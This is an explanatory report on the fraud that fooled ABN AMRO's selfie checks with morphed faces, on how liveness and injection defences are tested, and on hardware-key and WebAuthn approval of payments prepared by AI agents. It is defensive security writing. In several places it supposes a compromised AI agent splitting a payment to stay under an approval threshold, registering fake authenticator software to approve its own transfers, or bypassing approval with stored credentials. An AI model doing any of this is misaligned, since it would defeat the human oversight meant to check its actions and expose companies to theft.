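Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* reports the arrest of a second suspect on 28 October. The article does not name the bank, but it mentions an accomplice who was sentenced to two and a half years in June, so it very probably concerns the same case. The bank went to the police in May 2025, after an internal investigation found an account opened with a false identity document. A year earlier, the Dutch finance minister had told parliament that a face-recognition fraud then in the news had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen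 van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2024).

### What the man faked

The man altered photographs, which DutchNews.nl describes as doctored images of his own face and De Stentor as edited photos of real people. Both descriptions fit a picture that mixes the fraudster's features with the victim's. Patishman, an executive at the identity-verification company Regula, calls this face morphing in *The ABN AMRO Bank Case* (2026), while most newspapers call it a deepfake. Singal reports in *Beyond ‘deepfake’* (2026) that the company Persona and the University at Buffalo have published a classification of selfie fraud to give the industry a common language, because the terms are used so loosely.

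The public reports don't show that he swapped his face live on video. They also don't explain how the pictures reached the bank, as iProov acknowledges. Each possible route requires a different defence.

| How the picture may have reached the bank | What should have stopped it |
|---|---|
| He uploaded a finished file | An app that accepts only pictures it has taken itself |
| He held the picture up to the phone's camera | Detection of presentation attacks |
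| He fed the picture into the app in place of the camera's signal | Detection of injection attacks |

The bank's identity verification system judged the pictures to be genuine, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor oplichten bank met deepfake-technologie* (2026), so they must have passed the comparison with the photo on the identity document. It is unknown whether they also passed a liveness check. iProov, which sells "advanced liveness detection", blames the lack of it. Patishman, whose company also sells such checks, is more careful and notes that ABN AMRO has not disclosed its set-up.

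In a US government trial of liveness products, the median product missed 2% of attacks with screens and printouts. At that rate, the man would have needed about 2,350 attempts to get 47 accounts past the check. More likely, his pictures usually passed, because the bank's check did not test for this kind of fake or was bad at detecting it.

According to iProov, police in Hong Kong arrested eight people in April 2025 for a similar fraud. The eight had merged their own faces with the photos on 21 stolen identity cards. They made 44 applications for bank accounts, and about 30 succeeded.

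### The stages of a selfie check

Banks arrange these checks in different ways, but a thorough one has five stages.

1. The customer photographs an identity document. Software reads the name and number and looks for signs of forgery, such as a wrong typeface or a replaced photo.
2. The customer takes a selfie or a short video in the bank's app. The bank tries to establish capture integrity, meaning that the camera of this phone recorded the picture just now and that nobody has changed it since.
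3. A liveness check looks for signs that the camera saw a living person.
4. Face-matching software compares the selfie with the photo on the document.
5. The system combines the results. It opens the account, refuses, or passes a doubtful case to a member of staff.

A bank can reach the wrong conclusion even when every stage of the check produces a reasonable result. Patishman suggests that this happened at ABN AMRO, where the identity details belonged to a real person, a real man had posed for the selfie, and the two faces looked alike, but the man was not the rightful holder of the document.

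The document stage would be stronger if the app read the chip in the passport or identity card. The chip stores the holder's photo, signed by the issuing country, and many chips can also prove that they are not copies. Somebody who has only a scan of the document, such as one sent to a fake landlord, cannot supply the chip. This defence does not depend on how well software can draw a face, but it fails against a thief who has the document itself, as the group in Hong Kong apparently did.

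Even a perfect selfie check covers only the first two of the four questions, whether this is the right person and whether they are present now. A company could ask its manager for a selfie before paying the $500,000 invoice, but the selfie would not show that the manager had approved that amount, so the company would need another way to connect the selfie to the payment.

### How one picture can match two people

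Face matching works much like speaker verification, except that the lists of numbers describe faces. An idealised calculation shows why a blended picture can pass.

Let a be the list for the victim and b the list for the fraudster, both scaled to length 1, and suppose that the two people look unrelated, so that their similarity is 0. If w is the victim's share of the blend, then

similarity of the blend to the victim = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

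An equal blend, with w = 0.5, has a similarity of 0.71 to both the victim's face and the fraudster's. If the bank's threshold were 0.5, a blend with a victim's share of only 37% would pass. Real editing software mixes pictures, not lists of numbers, so these values are only a guide. But they help explain how a selfie can pass a face-matching check and still look more like the fraudster than the victim.

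Raising the match threshold is of limited help because it also rejects genuine customers who look different from their document photos, perhaps because the passport picture is nine years old or the selfie was taken in dim light. The fraudster can also make the false face look more like the victim. The bank had no picture of the fraudster to compare with, so his own features did not help the match and may have been there only because the software started from his selfie.

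Those leftover features gave the bank another chance to catch him. Patishman recommends looking for the same face, phone or pattern of behaviour in applications under different names. An application that looks plausible on its own is much less plausible when 46 others share its background or device.

Searching for repeated faces is harder than comparing two pictures. Suppose a bank compares each new selfie with those of one million existing customers. If the software confuses two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, the maximum rate allowed by NIST's login guidelines, every applicant will match about 100 other people by accident. The bank would need a much stricter threshold, and blended faces might then escape detection. In the idealised calculation, equal blends of one fraudster's face with those of two unrelated victims have a similarity of only 0.5 to each other. Repeated use of one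 phone is easier to spot, but a fraudster who knows about the check can use several.

### Passive and active liveness

Paravision, a company that makes face-recognition software, divides liveness products into two types. An active check requires special hardware or an action from the user, such as blinking or turning their head. A passive check runs in the background while the user takes a selfie.

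Passive software checks a selfie for signs that the camera is filming a screen, a paper picture or a mask. Filming a screen can produce a faint grid pattern, because the screen's pixels do not line up with those of the camera. Paper is flat and reflects light differently from skin. A mask may have a visible edge or fit badly around the eyes. Developers train a network on many genuine selfies and many such attacks, and the network then scores each new picture.

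An active check adds information over time. When a head turns, the nose moves further across the picture than the ears, which doesn't happen with a flat photograph. But the check takes longer, and some customers will misunderstand the instruction or be unable to follow it.

Neither type is always the stronger one. In the trial with the 2% median, two active and two passive products stopped every attack.

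Both types can fail against injection. A passive check looks only for traces of an object in front of the camera, such as a screen, paper or a mask. If the fraudster replaces the camera's signal with a file, there is no such object, and the software may find nothing wrong. If the file is a genuine video of the victim, stolen from an earlier check, the software will correctly classify it as showing a living person. The voice detector that let through loudspeaker recordings of real customers had the same problem.

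An altered picture like the ones in Amsterdam contains traces of the editing, but a program trained to find masks and screens may not detect them. The bank could add a deepfake detector to look for these traces, but a detector that works on one generator may fail on the next, as the tests on voices showed. A random instruction would stop a prepared file, but not necessarily a live face swap.

### Keeping injected pictures out

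Banks can rely less on detecting fake faces if they check where a picture came from. The most common method is device attestation, in which the phone supplies evidence that its software is genuine. Apple and Google both offer a version of it to app developers.

1. The bank's server sends the app a fresh random number.
2. The phone, or a service run by the maker of its operating system, produces a signed statement that includes the number. The statement identifies the app and may also report whether someone has tampered with the operating system.
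3. The server checks the signature and the random number.
4. If both are correct, the server accepts a selfie from that app in that session.

An emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer, should fail at the second step because it has no valid key. A modified copy of the bank's app that reads its video from a file should also fail at this step. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an earlier response.

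The statement covers the phone and the app, but it does not normally verify the picture on its way from the lens to the server. A fraudster who finds a flaw in the operating system may be able to change the camera's signal while the phone still reports no problem. The bank also has to decide how to handle customers whose phones are too old to give a good statement, and those who apply in a laptop's web browser, where the bank usually learns much less about the camera. If it lets these customers use a weaker check, fraudsters can choose it too.

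With signed capture, the camera, or software close to it, signs each picture as it records it. Any later change makes the signature invalid, so the bank can detect editing between the signing and the upload. The protection depends on where the signing takes place, because an app that signs whatever the operating system supplies as "camera video" will also sign a fake supplied under that name. Patishman mentions emerging standards for recording where a picture came from, but a bank can rely on them only if its customers' phones support them.

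In a coloured-light test, the phone's screen flashes a random sequence of colours while the customer looks at it, and the server checks whether the face in the video reflects the same colours at the right moments. With four colours and six flashes there are 4,096 possible sequences, so a prepared video will almost never contain the right one. The way the light falls on the nose and cheeks also gives some evidence that the face is solid. The customer only has to hold still, so the test is quicker than a series of head movements.

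This works less well in bright daylight, which overpowers the light from a phone. The sequence is also secret only until the screen shows it, so software that draws a false face in real time could in principle read the colours and tint the face to match. The server would then have to detect a slight delay or an unnatural reflection, which may become harder as the software improves.

These defences work best together. If attestation makes injection difficult, the fraudster has to go back to holding something up to a genuine camera, a presentation attack that leaves traces liveness software can detect. A more lifelike version of Chen and Xu's robot would be an exception, because a genuine phone would film it and sign the video, and light would fall on it naturally.

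It is hard to establish how common injection attacks have become. iProov reports that such attacks on iPhones and other Apple devices rose by 1,151% in the second half of 2025, compared with a year earlier. That percentage alone doesn't show how many attacks there were, since a rise from 100 to 1,251 would produce it. Brightside, which doesn't sell liveness detection, warns that most figures of this kind come from companies that do. It also cites reporting by MIT Technology Review that sellers on about two dozen Telegram channels offer stolen biometric data, deepfake generators and virtual-camera software.

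### Tests of masks, screens and photographs

Independent laboratories have mostly tested liveness products against presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that a large NIST evaluation in 2023 covered 82 passive programs and nine types of attack, using ordinary two-dimensional images. NIST set each program's threshold so that 1% of genuine users failed and counted the missed fakes, a figure that would be more useful to a bank that cares most about easy sign-ups. It then set the threshold so that 1% of fakes got through and counted the genuine users turned away, which would matter more to a bank concerned mainly with fraud.

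Combining several programs gave better results than using one, as expected if the programs make different mistakes. This suggests that a bank gains more from a second product that works differently from the first than from a similar one.

NIST ran the programs on stored pictures and videos, so nobody had to hold a phone or follow an instruction. According to ID R&D, which sells liveness software, the evaluation also did not cover injected images, active checks or methods that use special hardware. NIST did keep some of the attacks secret from the developers, which made it harder for them to tune their programs to the test.

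The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run trials that are closer to what a customer does. The earlier round, called the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, tested active and passive products on several models of phone. The median product in that round missed 2% of screens and printouts. One product missed 88% of them, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

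Results also depended on the phone. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that ID R&D's product missed no attacks. On two Android phones, it also rejected no more than 3% of genuine users, the limit DHS set, but it exceeded that limit on an iPhone 14. A bank can't choose its customers' phones, so it needs results for each common model.

The latest round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, ran in 2025 at the Maryland Test Facility and tested the document, face-matching and liveness stages separately. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* says that the matching and liveness tests both used ordinary smartphones, and that 1,632 volunteers took part in the matching test. Companies were announcing their liveness results by March 2026.

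| Stage | Products tested | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Document | at least 5 | Two met the limit for accepting false documents |
| Face match | 16 | 10 met all the minimum requirements, and 5 met the stricter goals |
| Liveness | 18 (6 active, 12 passive) | The best missed no attacks, but results varied widely |

Document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one of the two products that met the limit still accepted nearly 5.7% of false documents. Another product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of false ones. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of false ones, so it was at least three times as likely to accept a forgery as a real passport or licence.

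Face matching did much better, though Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* notes that some products made errors as early as cropping the face from the document photo. Its headline also suggests that products differed widely when an attacker targeted a particular person.

According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, liveness detection was more effective than document checks but far less effective than face matching. This would have helped the man in Amsterdam, because his pictures were made to pass face matching, the most reliable of the three stages.

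### The best products

In the DHS trial, Identy.io's active product had a missed-fake rate of 0%, the best of all 18 products, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. It stopped attacks in all three classes that DHS used, including class C attacks, which require special equipment and considerable effort.

Paravision (2026) announced that its product was the only passive one to meet every DHS requirement, and that it beat the best active product on both security and ease of use. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which led the active group according to Biometric Update, also announced that it had met every requirement. Aware entered one active and one passive product. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports Aware's statement that its active product blocked all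 attacks in classes A and B, and its passive product blocked all attacks in class C.

The companies announced these results, but DHS ran the tests, so the results are much stronger evidence than a company's test of its own product. They show that good software can stop a wide range of masks, screens and photographs on ordinary phones. Paravision's statement also implies that the other 11 passive products each failed at least one requirement. Some may have failed because they were slow or rejected too many genuine users, which annoys customers but does not help a fraudster.

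DHS publishes the results under code names such as PAD-A2. Companies with good results tend to identify themselves, but the maker of a product that missed 88% of attacks has no reason to. A bank reading press releases will therefore get too favourable a picture of the market, and should ask any supplier that took part for its code name.

A product with a perfect score may also miss some attacks. One that misses 1% of attacks has a 37% chance of stopping 100 in a row. If 18 such products each faced 100 attacks, six or seven of them would probably get a perfect score. Testing with more attacks reduces the uncertainty, but even after 1,000 attacks without a miss, the true miss rate could be about 0.3%.

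### Tests with face swaps

The trials measured how well the products detect fakes shown to a camera, so the results don't show how well they would detect injected deepfakes. The closest published figures come from researchers' own systems. The system that Firc and colleagues built to detect live face swaps missed 2.8% of the fakes, close to the median for screens and printouts in the earlier DHS trial. But it rejected 11.1% of genuine users, nearly four times the limit DHS set for commercial products.

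The comparison is rough because Firc and colleagues' test was so small, but the difference in false alarms may still matter to a bank. With 100,000 genuine applicants a year, a bank would turn away or refer to staff 3,000 of them at a false alarm rate of 3%, and 11,100 at a rate of 11.1%. Banks under pressure to open accounts quickly may respond by lowering the threshold, which lets more fakes through.

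Human reviewers can only partly substitute for better software. A reviewer caught the mismatch between a woman's document and a man's face, but in the experiments on synthetic faces most viewers did little better than guessing. Reviewers are more useful for noticing inconsistencies in an application, especially if the bank shows them other applications from the same phone.

### What a certificate covers

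Suppliers of liveness software often advertise that a laboratory has tested it under ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks and reporting the results. Testers calculate the missed-fake rate separately for each kind of attack, so good results against a hundred easy printouts can't hide a bad result against masks. The standard does not set a pass mark. Laboratories and certification schemes choose their own, along with the number of attacks and the quality of the masks, so two products advertised this way may have been tested very differently.

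The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, certifies biometric components under its own scheme. The scheme's rules, *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025), go back to drafts from 2017, which already included procedures for testing presentation attacks.

None of this covers virtual cameras, which fall under a separate European technical specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099. An injection attack needs a way to get data into the system, such as a virtual camera or a tampered app, and something to send, such as a recording or a face swap. A product may block virtual cameras but fail to recognise face swaps, or the other way round, so testers need to vary both the route and the content. A good result on an injection test does not show that a product can detect masks or screens held up to a genuine camera, so a bank needs both kinds of test.

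iProov advises buyers to look for the specification's High level, and for Level 4 in a scheme run by the testing company Ingenium. It sells a product in this market and has an interest in demanding standards. But its advice to distrust any claim without an accredited test behind it is sensible, and applies equally to iProov.

NIST's 2025 guidelines also cover injection. According to iProov, they make detecting it mandatory at the higher assurance levels, which are for services that need more certainty about who someone is. An app with device attestation can come close to meeting NIST's login rule that the sensor be authenticated, but a web page that accepts an uploaded photograph cannot. The guidelines are for US agencies and did not bind ABN AMRO.

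Even where such rules apply, passing a test once may not be enough. If a check misses fakes at a rate just under NIST's 7% limit for logins, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about an even chance of getting through at least once, unless the bank limits the attempts or notices that they come from the same phone. A certificate also covers only the version the laboratory tested, against the attacks available at the time. The supplier may update its software every month, and the bank may lower the threshold after customers complain. To find out what its check accepts, a bank has to attack the version its customers use, on their phones, both with pictures shown to the camera and with pictures fed directly into the software.

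## Hardware keys for approving agent actions: the Yubico, IBM and Auth0 system

In March 2026, IBM, Auth0 and Yubico described a way to use a physical key to connect a manager to the specific payment being approved, which a selfie check does not do. IBM supplies the AI agents, Auth0 supplies the software that handles identities and approval requests, and Yubico supplies the YubiKey, a small authenticator that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. A post on Yubico's website, co-written by Kaul of IBM Consulting, uses a $500,000 transfer to "Vendor X" as its example.

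### From the agent's request to the touch of a key

The system works in five steps.

1. An IBM agent prepares an action, such as the transfer.
2. A policy engine, a program that applies the company's rules, decides whether the action needs a person's approval. If it doesn't, the agent carries on.
3. If it does, the agent pauses and Auth0 sends a request to the person with authority to decide. The request includes the details, for example "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X."
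4. That person reads the request and rejects it, or approves it by touching a YubiKey.
5. After an approval, the action goes ahead.

Kaul suggests requiring approval for transfers above a set amount, dealings with new counterparties, access to very sensitive documents, new code in critical systems, and security measures that could take a system offline. The manager might then see five requests a day instead of 200. But if approval starts at $100,000, a compromised agent could split the $500,000 into six payments and never trigger it, so the policy engine should also add up what each supplier receives over a week or a month.

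The system sends the approval request using Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard for getting a person's consent on a different device from the one where the request began. An ordinary login sends the user's browser to a login page and back, which doesn't suit an agent working overnight because the manager isn't there to use the browser. With CIBA, the agent's software tells the identity server (here Auth0's) who the approver is. The server replies with a request number and contacts the approver on a device they registered earlier. The agent's software can then check every few seconds for a decision. If the approver agrees, the server issues an access token, a piece of data that other systems accept as permission to act.

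The approval request travels over a separate channel as long as the agent can't change which device the server contacts. At Fideuram, the fraudsters supplied the voice and the emails that confirmed their own request. In this system, the company's records determine where the approval request goes. The description of the payment still comes from the agent's side, so it can be wrong even if the channel is secure.

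CIBA doesn't prescribe how the approver proves who they are, and the companies' announcements don't explain exactly what the YubiKey signs. In an ordinary login, the key signs only a random number. If it does the same here, Auth0's records would connect the login to the transfer, and a bank that received the token would have to trust those records. It is safer for the key to sign something computed from the transfer itself, because the bank can then check the signed approval without relying on Auth0.

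### What a passkey signs

W3C's *Web Authentication* defines WebAuthn, the web standard that YubiKeys and passkeys use. When the manager registers with a site, the authenticator creates a private key, which is a very large secret number, and a matching public key, then gives the public key to the site. Creating a signature requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can check it. Each passkey belongs to one site, and the browser and the authenticator together prevent other sites from using it.

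To request a signature, the site sends a challenge, normally a fresh random number. The browser writes the challenge and the origin, which is the web address of the page requesting the signature, into a short record called the client data. It then computes the record's hash, a short value that can be calculated from data of any length. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

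The authenticator receives the hash and the name of the site, but not the page itself. It adds its own record, the authenticator data, which contains a hash of the site's name, a counter and several flags. Each flag is a single bit that records a fact such as whether somebody touched the device. According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, the signature covers

authenticatorData ‖ SHA-256(clientData)

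where ‖ means that one follows directly after the other. Neither record normally mentions a payment, but the site chooses the challenge and can compute it from one.

### Signing a $500,000 transfer

Suppose the bank runs the approval page itself and the manager has registered a YubiKey there.

1. The bank writes the action in a fixed form and stores it. Call this text A:

   `action=transfer; amount=500000.00; currency=USD; payee=Vendor X; account=12345678; expires=2026-12-05T16:00Z`

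2. It generates a random number N of 256 bits, computes c = SHA-256(N ‖ A), and sends c as the challenge. The page shows the manager the details in A.
3. The manager reads them, enters a PIN and touches the key. The key signs D ‖ SHA-256(C), where D is the authenticator data and C is the client data containing c.
4. The bank recomputes c from its own copies of N and A and checks that C contains the same value. It checks that the origin in C is its approval page, that D contains the hash of its own site's name, and that the flags record both the touch and the PIN. It then checks the signature with the manager's public key.
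5. If everything matches and the approval has not expired, the bank marks N as used and pays exactly what A specifies. It ignores any amount or account number that the agent sends later.

The fixed form is necessary because "500,000" and "500000.00" mean the same to the manager but have different hashes. The text must include the account number because otherwise a thief could keep the name "Vendor X" and substitute his own account.

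Suppose that, after the manager has signed, malicious software changes the amount to $5,000,000. The bank recomputes the challenge from the altered text and gets a different value from the one in the client data, so it rejects the request. The attacker could replace the challenge in the client data too, but the hash of that data would then differ from the one the key signed, and the signature check would fail.

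The arithmetic shows why. In ECDSA, a common signature method, G is a publicly known point on a curve and n is the number of different points that adding G to itself can produce. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG. Let z be the hash of everything the key signs, written as a number. The key picks a fresh secret number k, computes the point R = kG, takes r from R's horizontal coordinate, and computes

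s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n

The signature is the pair (r, s). The bank doesn't know d or k, but it can compute

s⁻¹zG + s⁻¹rQ

which equals R if nothing has changed, so its horizontal coordinate gives r. With the altered amount, the hash is a different number z′, and the same calculation gives

R + s⁻¹(z′ − z)G

The extra term moves the result to a different point. The chance that this point gives the same r is less than 1 in 10⁷⁶.

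| What the attacker tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Changes the amount or account after the manager signs | The challenge or the signature doesn't match, and the bank refuses |
| Submits last month's approval again | The bank has already used that random number |
| Sends the manager to a lookalike site | The key has no passkey for that site, and the browser records the wrong origin |
| Changes the amount before the manager signs and shows him the old one | Everything matches, and the bank pays $5,000,000 |

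The last attack works because a YubiKey has no screen and signs whatever hash it receives, a weakness that thieves exploited in a different signing system at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

The bank must also be unable to pay without a valid signature. If the agent holds a password that lets it send money directly, it can skip the approval. Albert Biketi, Yubico's product chief, calls a hardware approval without that restriction "a signature with no enforcement point" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Yubico & Delinea link AI actions to human approval*). The article describes another Yubico partnership, with the access-control company Delinea, in which a person signs a "Role Delegation Token" with a YubiKey and Delinea's software controls whether the agent may proceed.

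### Why a better deepfake can't forge the signature

A perfect clone of the manager's voice contains no information about the private key d. The bank's check uses only numbers, so a more lifelike face or voice can't change the result. A fraudster must either obtain d or get the device that holds it to sign.

He could try to calculate d from the public key. For P-256, the curve this method commonly uses, the best publicly known way takes around 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer, far more than anyone can perform. A large quantum computer could do it much faster, and a new mathematical discovery, perhaps one made by AI, might also make it much faster. Companies would then have to change the signature method. Digital-Hanko, one of the prototypes in Yubico's *Code and connections*, already uses signatures intended to withstand quantum computers.

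A fraudster can still use a deepfake to trick the manager into touching the real key, or to trick a help desk into registering the fraudster's own key.

### Yubico's firmware 5.8

On 21 July 2026, Yubico (2026) began selling YubiKeys with new firmware, version 5.8. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* describes a payment feature that lets customers use a passkey created with their bank on a merchant's site without first going to the bank's page. The most relevant addition for approving an agent's actions is previewSign, a preview of a signing function.

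An ordinary passkey signature always covers the client data and authenticator data, so only software that supports this format can check it. With previewSign, the hardware key signs the application's own data unchanged, so programs that handle signed PDFs or secure email can check the signature. previewSign uses a separate signing key, which the owner can't use to log in.

The unchanged data has no origin or flags unless the developer adds them, so a site can't check a flag in each approval to see whether someone entered a PIN. The touch or PIN requirement is set when the signing key is created, and the site has to check it then.

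In August, Yubico invited developers to build prototypes with the new firmware. Two of the prototypes, ActionSeal and SpendGuard, hashed the payee, the amount, the action and a number used only once. Changing a single byte after approval made verification fail, as in the transfer to Vendor X. An ordinary passkey gives the same protection when the challenge is computed from the action. One participant therefore overstated the difference in saying that an ordinary passkey signature shows only that a key is present, whereas previewSign shows that the key approved those exact bytes. The advantage of previewSign is that systems outside the web can check the approval more easily.

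A third prototype let one touch authorise a group of agents for a period. It used Asynchronous Remote Key Generation, a method for deriving many public keys from a single one without touching the device each time. People who check the signatures can't tell that the keys belong together, which protects privacy. But the person is approving a period of activity in advance, not each action.

### How widely companies use it

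Signed approvals with these keys are at an early stage. Yubico expects previewSign to change before the specification is final and warns developers not to rely on the experimental key-generation code in production. For production signing, Yubico's *YubiKey 5.8 Early Access* directs developers to PIV, an older smart-card function.

No stable browser supported the extension as of 7 September, so developers have to use Yubico's own software tools, according to *Passkey Signing* (Delitz, 2026). W3C completed WebAuthn Level 3, the latest version, on 25 August, according to *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (PPC Land, 2026). Yubico has proposed the signing function for Level 4.

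Companies that want these functions also have to buy new keys, because they can't update the firmware on a YubiKey. The FIPS models, which meet a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, still have the older firmware.

A company can still put a payment's hash in an ordinary passkey challenge today. But there is little public evidence that companies use the joint system. IT Brief New Zealand's *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions* (2026) calls it a "proposed setup" and names no customers. Neither the article nor the companies' post reports how many approvals the system has handled or how often people wrongly approved a request.

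The developer embesozzi describes a working prototype of a similar idea with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When the agent attempts a protected administrative task, a gateway pauses it and sends a WebAuthn challenge. The user approves with a passkey that cannot leave the device, the server verifies the signature, and the agent continues. Everything happens in the terminal where the agent is running, which is convenient, but the approval doesn't use a separate channel, and software that controls the terminal might also control what the user reads there. A local script, not a browser, requests the signature, so the server may have to trust that script to report the origin correctly.

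### A touch and a PIN

Two of the flags matter most for an approval. The user-presence flag records that somebody touched the authenticator or made a similar gesture. The user-verification flag records that the authenticator also checked a PIN or a biometric such as a fingerprint.

Kaul writes that the tap ensures that "the approving individual is physically present". On an ordinary YubiKey, a touch alone ensures only that someone is present, because the key can't distinguish a manager's finger from an assistant's. The FIDO Alliance goes further and describes a touch as proof that a human "consciously authorized" an agent's action, but a person may touch a blinking key out of habit, without reading the request.

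User verification makes it harder for someone else to use the key, and Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing* recommends it. WebAuthn lets a site mark verification as "required", "preferred" or "discouraged". A bank should require it and check the user verification flag in every response, because a site that marks it "preferred" may accept a signature made with a touch alone. Even then, an assistant who knows the manager's PIN can pass verification.

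### Checking that the hardware is genuine

The flags are also only as reliable as the device that sets them. A programmer can write software that creates a private key, sets both flags and produces a valid signature without any person present. An agent that gained access to the manager's account could try to register such a program and approve its own payments.

The defence is attestation, which a security key performs at registration. Apple and Google use a version of it to show a bank that a selfie came from a genuine app.

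1. The manufacturer puts a special attestation key and a certificate in each device.
2. When the manager registers, the YubiKey creates the new passkey and signs its public key with the attestation key.
3. The bank checks that the certificate comes from Yubico and that it accepts this model for approvals.
4. The bank stores the public key. Later it trusts the flags in signatures from that passkey, because it knows what kind of device sets them.

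A software imitation fails at the third step because it has no genuine attestation key. The bank has to require attestation, since WebAuthn lets sites accept passkeys without it. Attestation is even more important for previewSign, because that signature contains no flags. The signing key's attestation instead records whether the device will require a touch or a PIN.

To protect privacy, ordinary attestation identifies the model but not the individual device. Enterprise attestation also identifies the device, so a company can confirm that a passkey is in the YubiKey it gave the manager. With firmware 5.8, one key can store 16 site names for this purpose, up from two, so the company can use the same key with several identity systems and with separate test and production sites. Attestation can't show who is holding the device, and a genuine device may still have a security flaw.

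### Passkeys that sync

Syncing a passkey through a cloud account makes it much easier to replace a broken phone. But a valid signature then shows only that one of the owner's devices used the key, or that someone used a copy obtained through the account.

Two more WebAuthn flags show whether a passkey can be backed up and whether it currently is. A bank can use these flags to reject passkeys that can be backed up, but it again needs attestation to trust them, because software can set them falsely. Synced passkeys often lack attestation that would let the bank identify the device holding the key.

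They may be adequate for logging in to a shop. For a $500,000 payment, it is reasonable to require a key that can't leave its hardware and to register a spare in case the first is lost.

OpenAI has made a similar distinction for access to its models. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets vetted people use models with fewer restrictions for defensive security work. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that individual members would need stronger account protection from 1 June to use its most cyber-capable models, but still allowed passkeys stored in software. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) said these members would need hardware-backed passkeys by 1 September or return to default access. Yubico (2026), which supplies keys to OpenAI's users at a reduced price, reports that the requirement took effect on that date.

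Yubico describes the rule as applying to all members, but OpenAI applied it to individuals in its July announcement. Under the April rules, organisations could instead confirm that their own login system resists phishing.

This rule still covers only logging in, so a researcher uses the key to enter the account but doesn't have to approve each action the model takes afterwards. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* puts the number of passkeys in use at three billion, but that figure doesn't show how many companies use them for signed approvals.

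### A fingerprint matched inside the key

The YubiKey Bio reads a fingerprint and compares it with a stored template inside the device, much as a phone does with its owner's face. The bank receives only a signature with the user-verification flag set.

Sending fingerprints to a server would make large-scale attacks much easier. Suppose criminals have stolen fingerprint images of 10,000 customers and can copy a print with a method that works one time in five. If the server accepts data from any device, they could attack all 10,000 customers from one room and get into about 2,000 accounts. If the customers used fingerprint keys instead, the criminals would have to steal 10,000 devices and make a false finger for each. A break-in at the bank could also expose every fingerprint template on its server. When keys match prints internally, the bank stores only public keys, which can't be used to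 sign.

But someone who has the key and its PIN can usually add another fingerprint, and the key's signatures look the same whichever fingerprint is used. A server with a verified record of the manager's fingerprint might notice the difference. Matching fingerprints inside the key therefore protects well against distant criminals but less well against people close to the manager, such as an assistant or relative.

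### Stolen keys, borrowed keys and force

The FIDO standard for security keys allows a thief who has the key but not the PIN at most eight wrong guesses in a row before the key locks. Eight guesses have about a 1 in 1,250 chance of finding a randomly chosen four-digit PIN. The chance is higher if the manager chose a common PIN such as 1234. Firmware 5.8 lets software show users when a key enforces stricter PIN rules.

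One of the two keys Yubico offers OpenAI's users is a small model meant to stay in the laptop, which is convenient, but someone who steals the laptop gets the key too. Malicious software on that laptop could also record the PIN as the manager types it, then wait for him to touch the key for some other reason. Keeping the approval key in a drawer and plugging it in only for large payments reduces the time in which this can happen.

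A borrowed key is harder to guard against than a stolen one because nobody reports it missing. A manager who goes on holiday may leave the key and PIN with an assistant so that suppliers get paid. The bank would see the right device, a fresh challenge, the correct amount and both flags. Kaul claims that the system provides "non-repudiation", meaning clear proof that a particular verified person gave the approval. The signature is good evidence that someone used the manager's key, but the company would need other evidence to show who used it. The company can make borrowing less tempting by giving the assistant a separate key and formal authority to approve payments up to a lower limit.

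A manager who enters the PIN because someone is threatening his family also produces the same signature as one who approves freely. For the largest payments, a company can require a second key held by someone elsewhere and a delay during which either person can cancel, but the threatened manager still needs a safe chance to raise the alarm.

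## Payments by AI agents: Verifiable Intent and approval in advance

European law already requires banks to tie an approval to a particular payment, much as the signed transfer to Vendor X does. Since September 2019, banks in the EU have had to use strong customer authentication for electronic payments unless an exemption applies, which means checking at least two independent things, such as a PIN and a registered phone. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) dates the requirement to 2020, probably because regulators gave online card payments more time.

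For a remote payment, the code that authentication produces must also be specific to the amount and the payee, a requirement called dynamic linking. If malicious software changes either detail, the code becomes invalid and the bank must refuse the payment. According to Corbado, a company that sells passkey software, the bank's server may calculate the code instead of the customer's phone, as long as the customer sees the correct details. Dynamic linking does not cover what the customer is buying or whether the payee is honest.

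### Secure Payment Confirmation

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) describes a standard way to put the payment details into a passkey signature.

1. The bank sends the shop's website a random challenge and a list of the customer's passkeys.
2. The website gives the browser the payee, the amount and the card.
3. The browser shows these details in its own window, which the website's code cannot alter.
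4. The customer agrees and unlocks the passkey, which signs the details and the challenge together.
5. The shop forwards the signature to the bank, which checks it before paying.

A bank can get a similar result by computing an ordinary passkey challenge from the payment details, but W3C calls that a misuse of a field meant to prevent replay. Every bank would have to invent its own format, and the browser wouldn't be required to show the customer the payment details. W3C's method also helps with passkeys that sync between devices, because the browser can add a second signature with a key that stays on one device. Malware that controls the browser could still show false details.

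### Fraud with and without strong authentication

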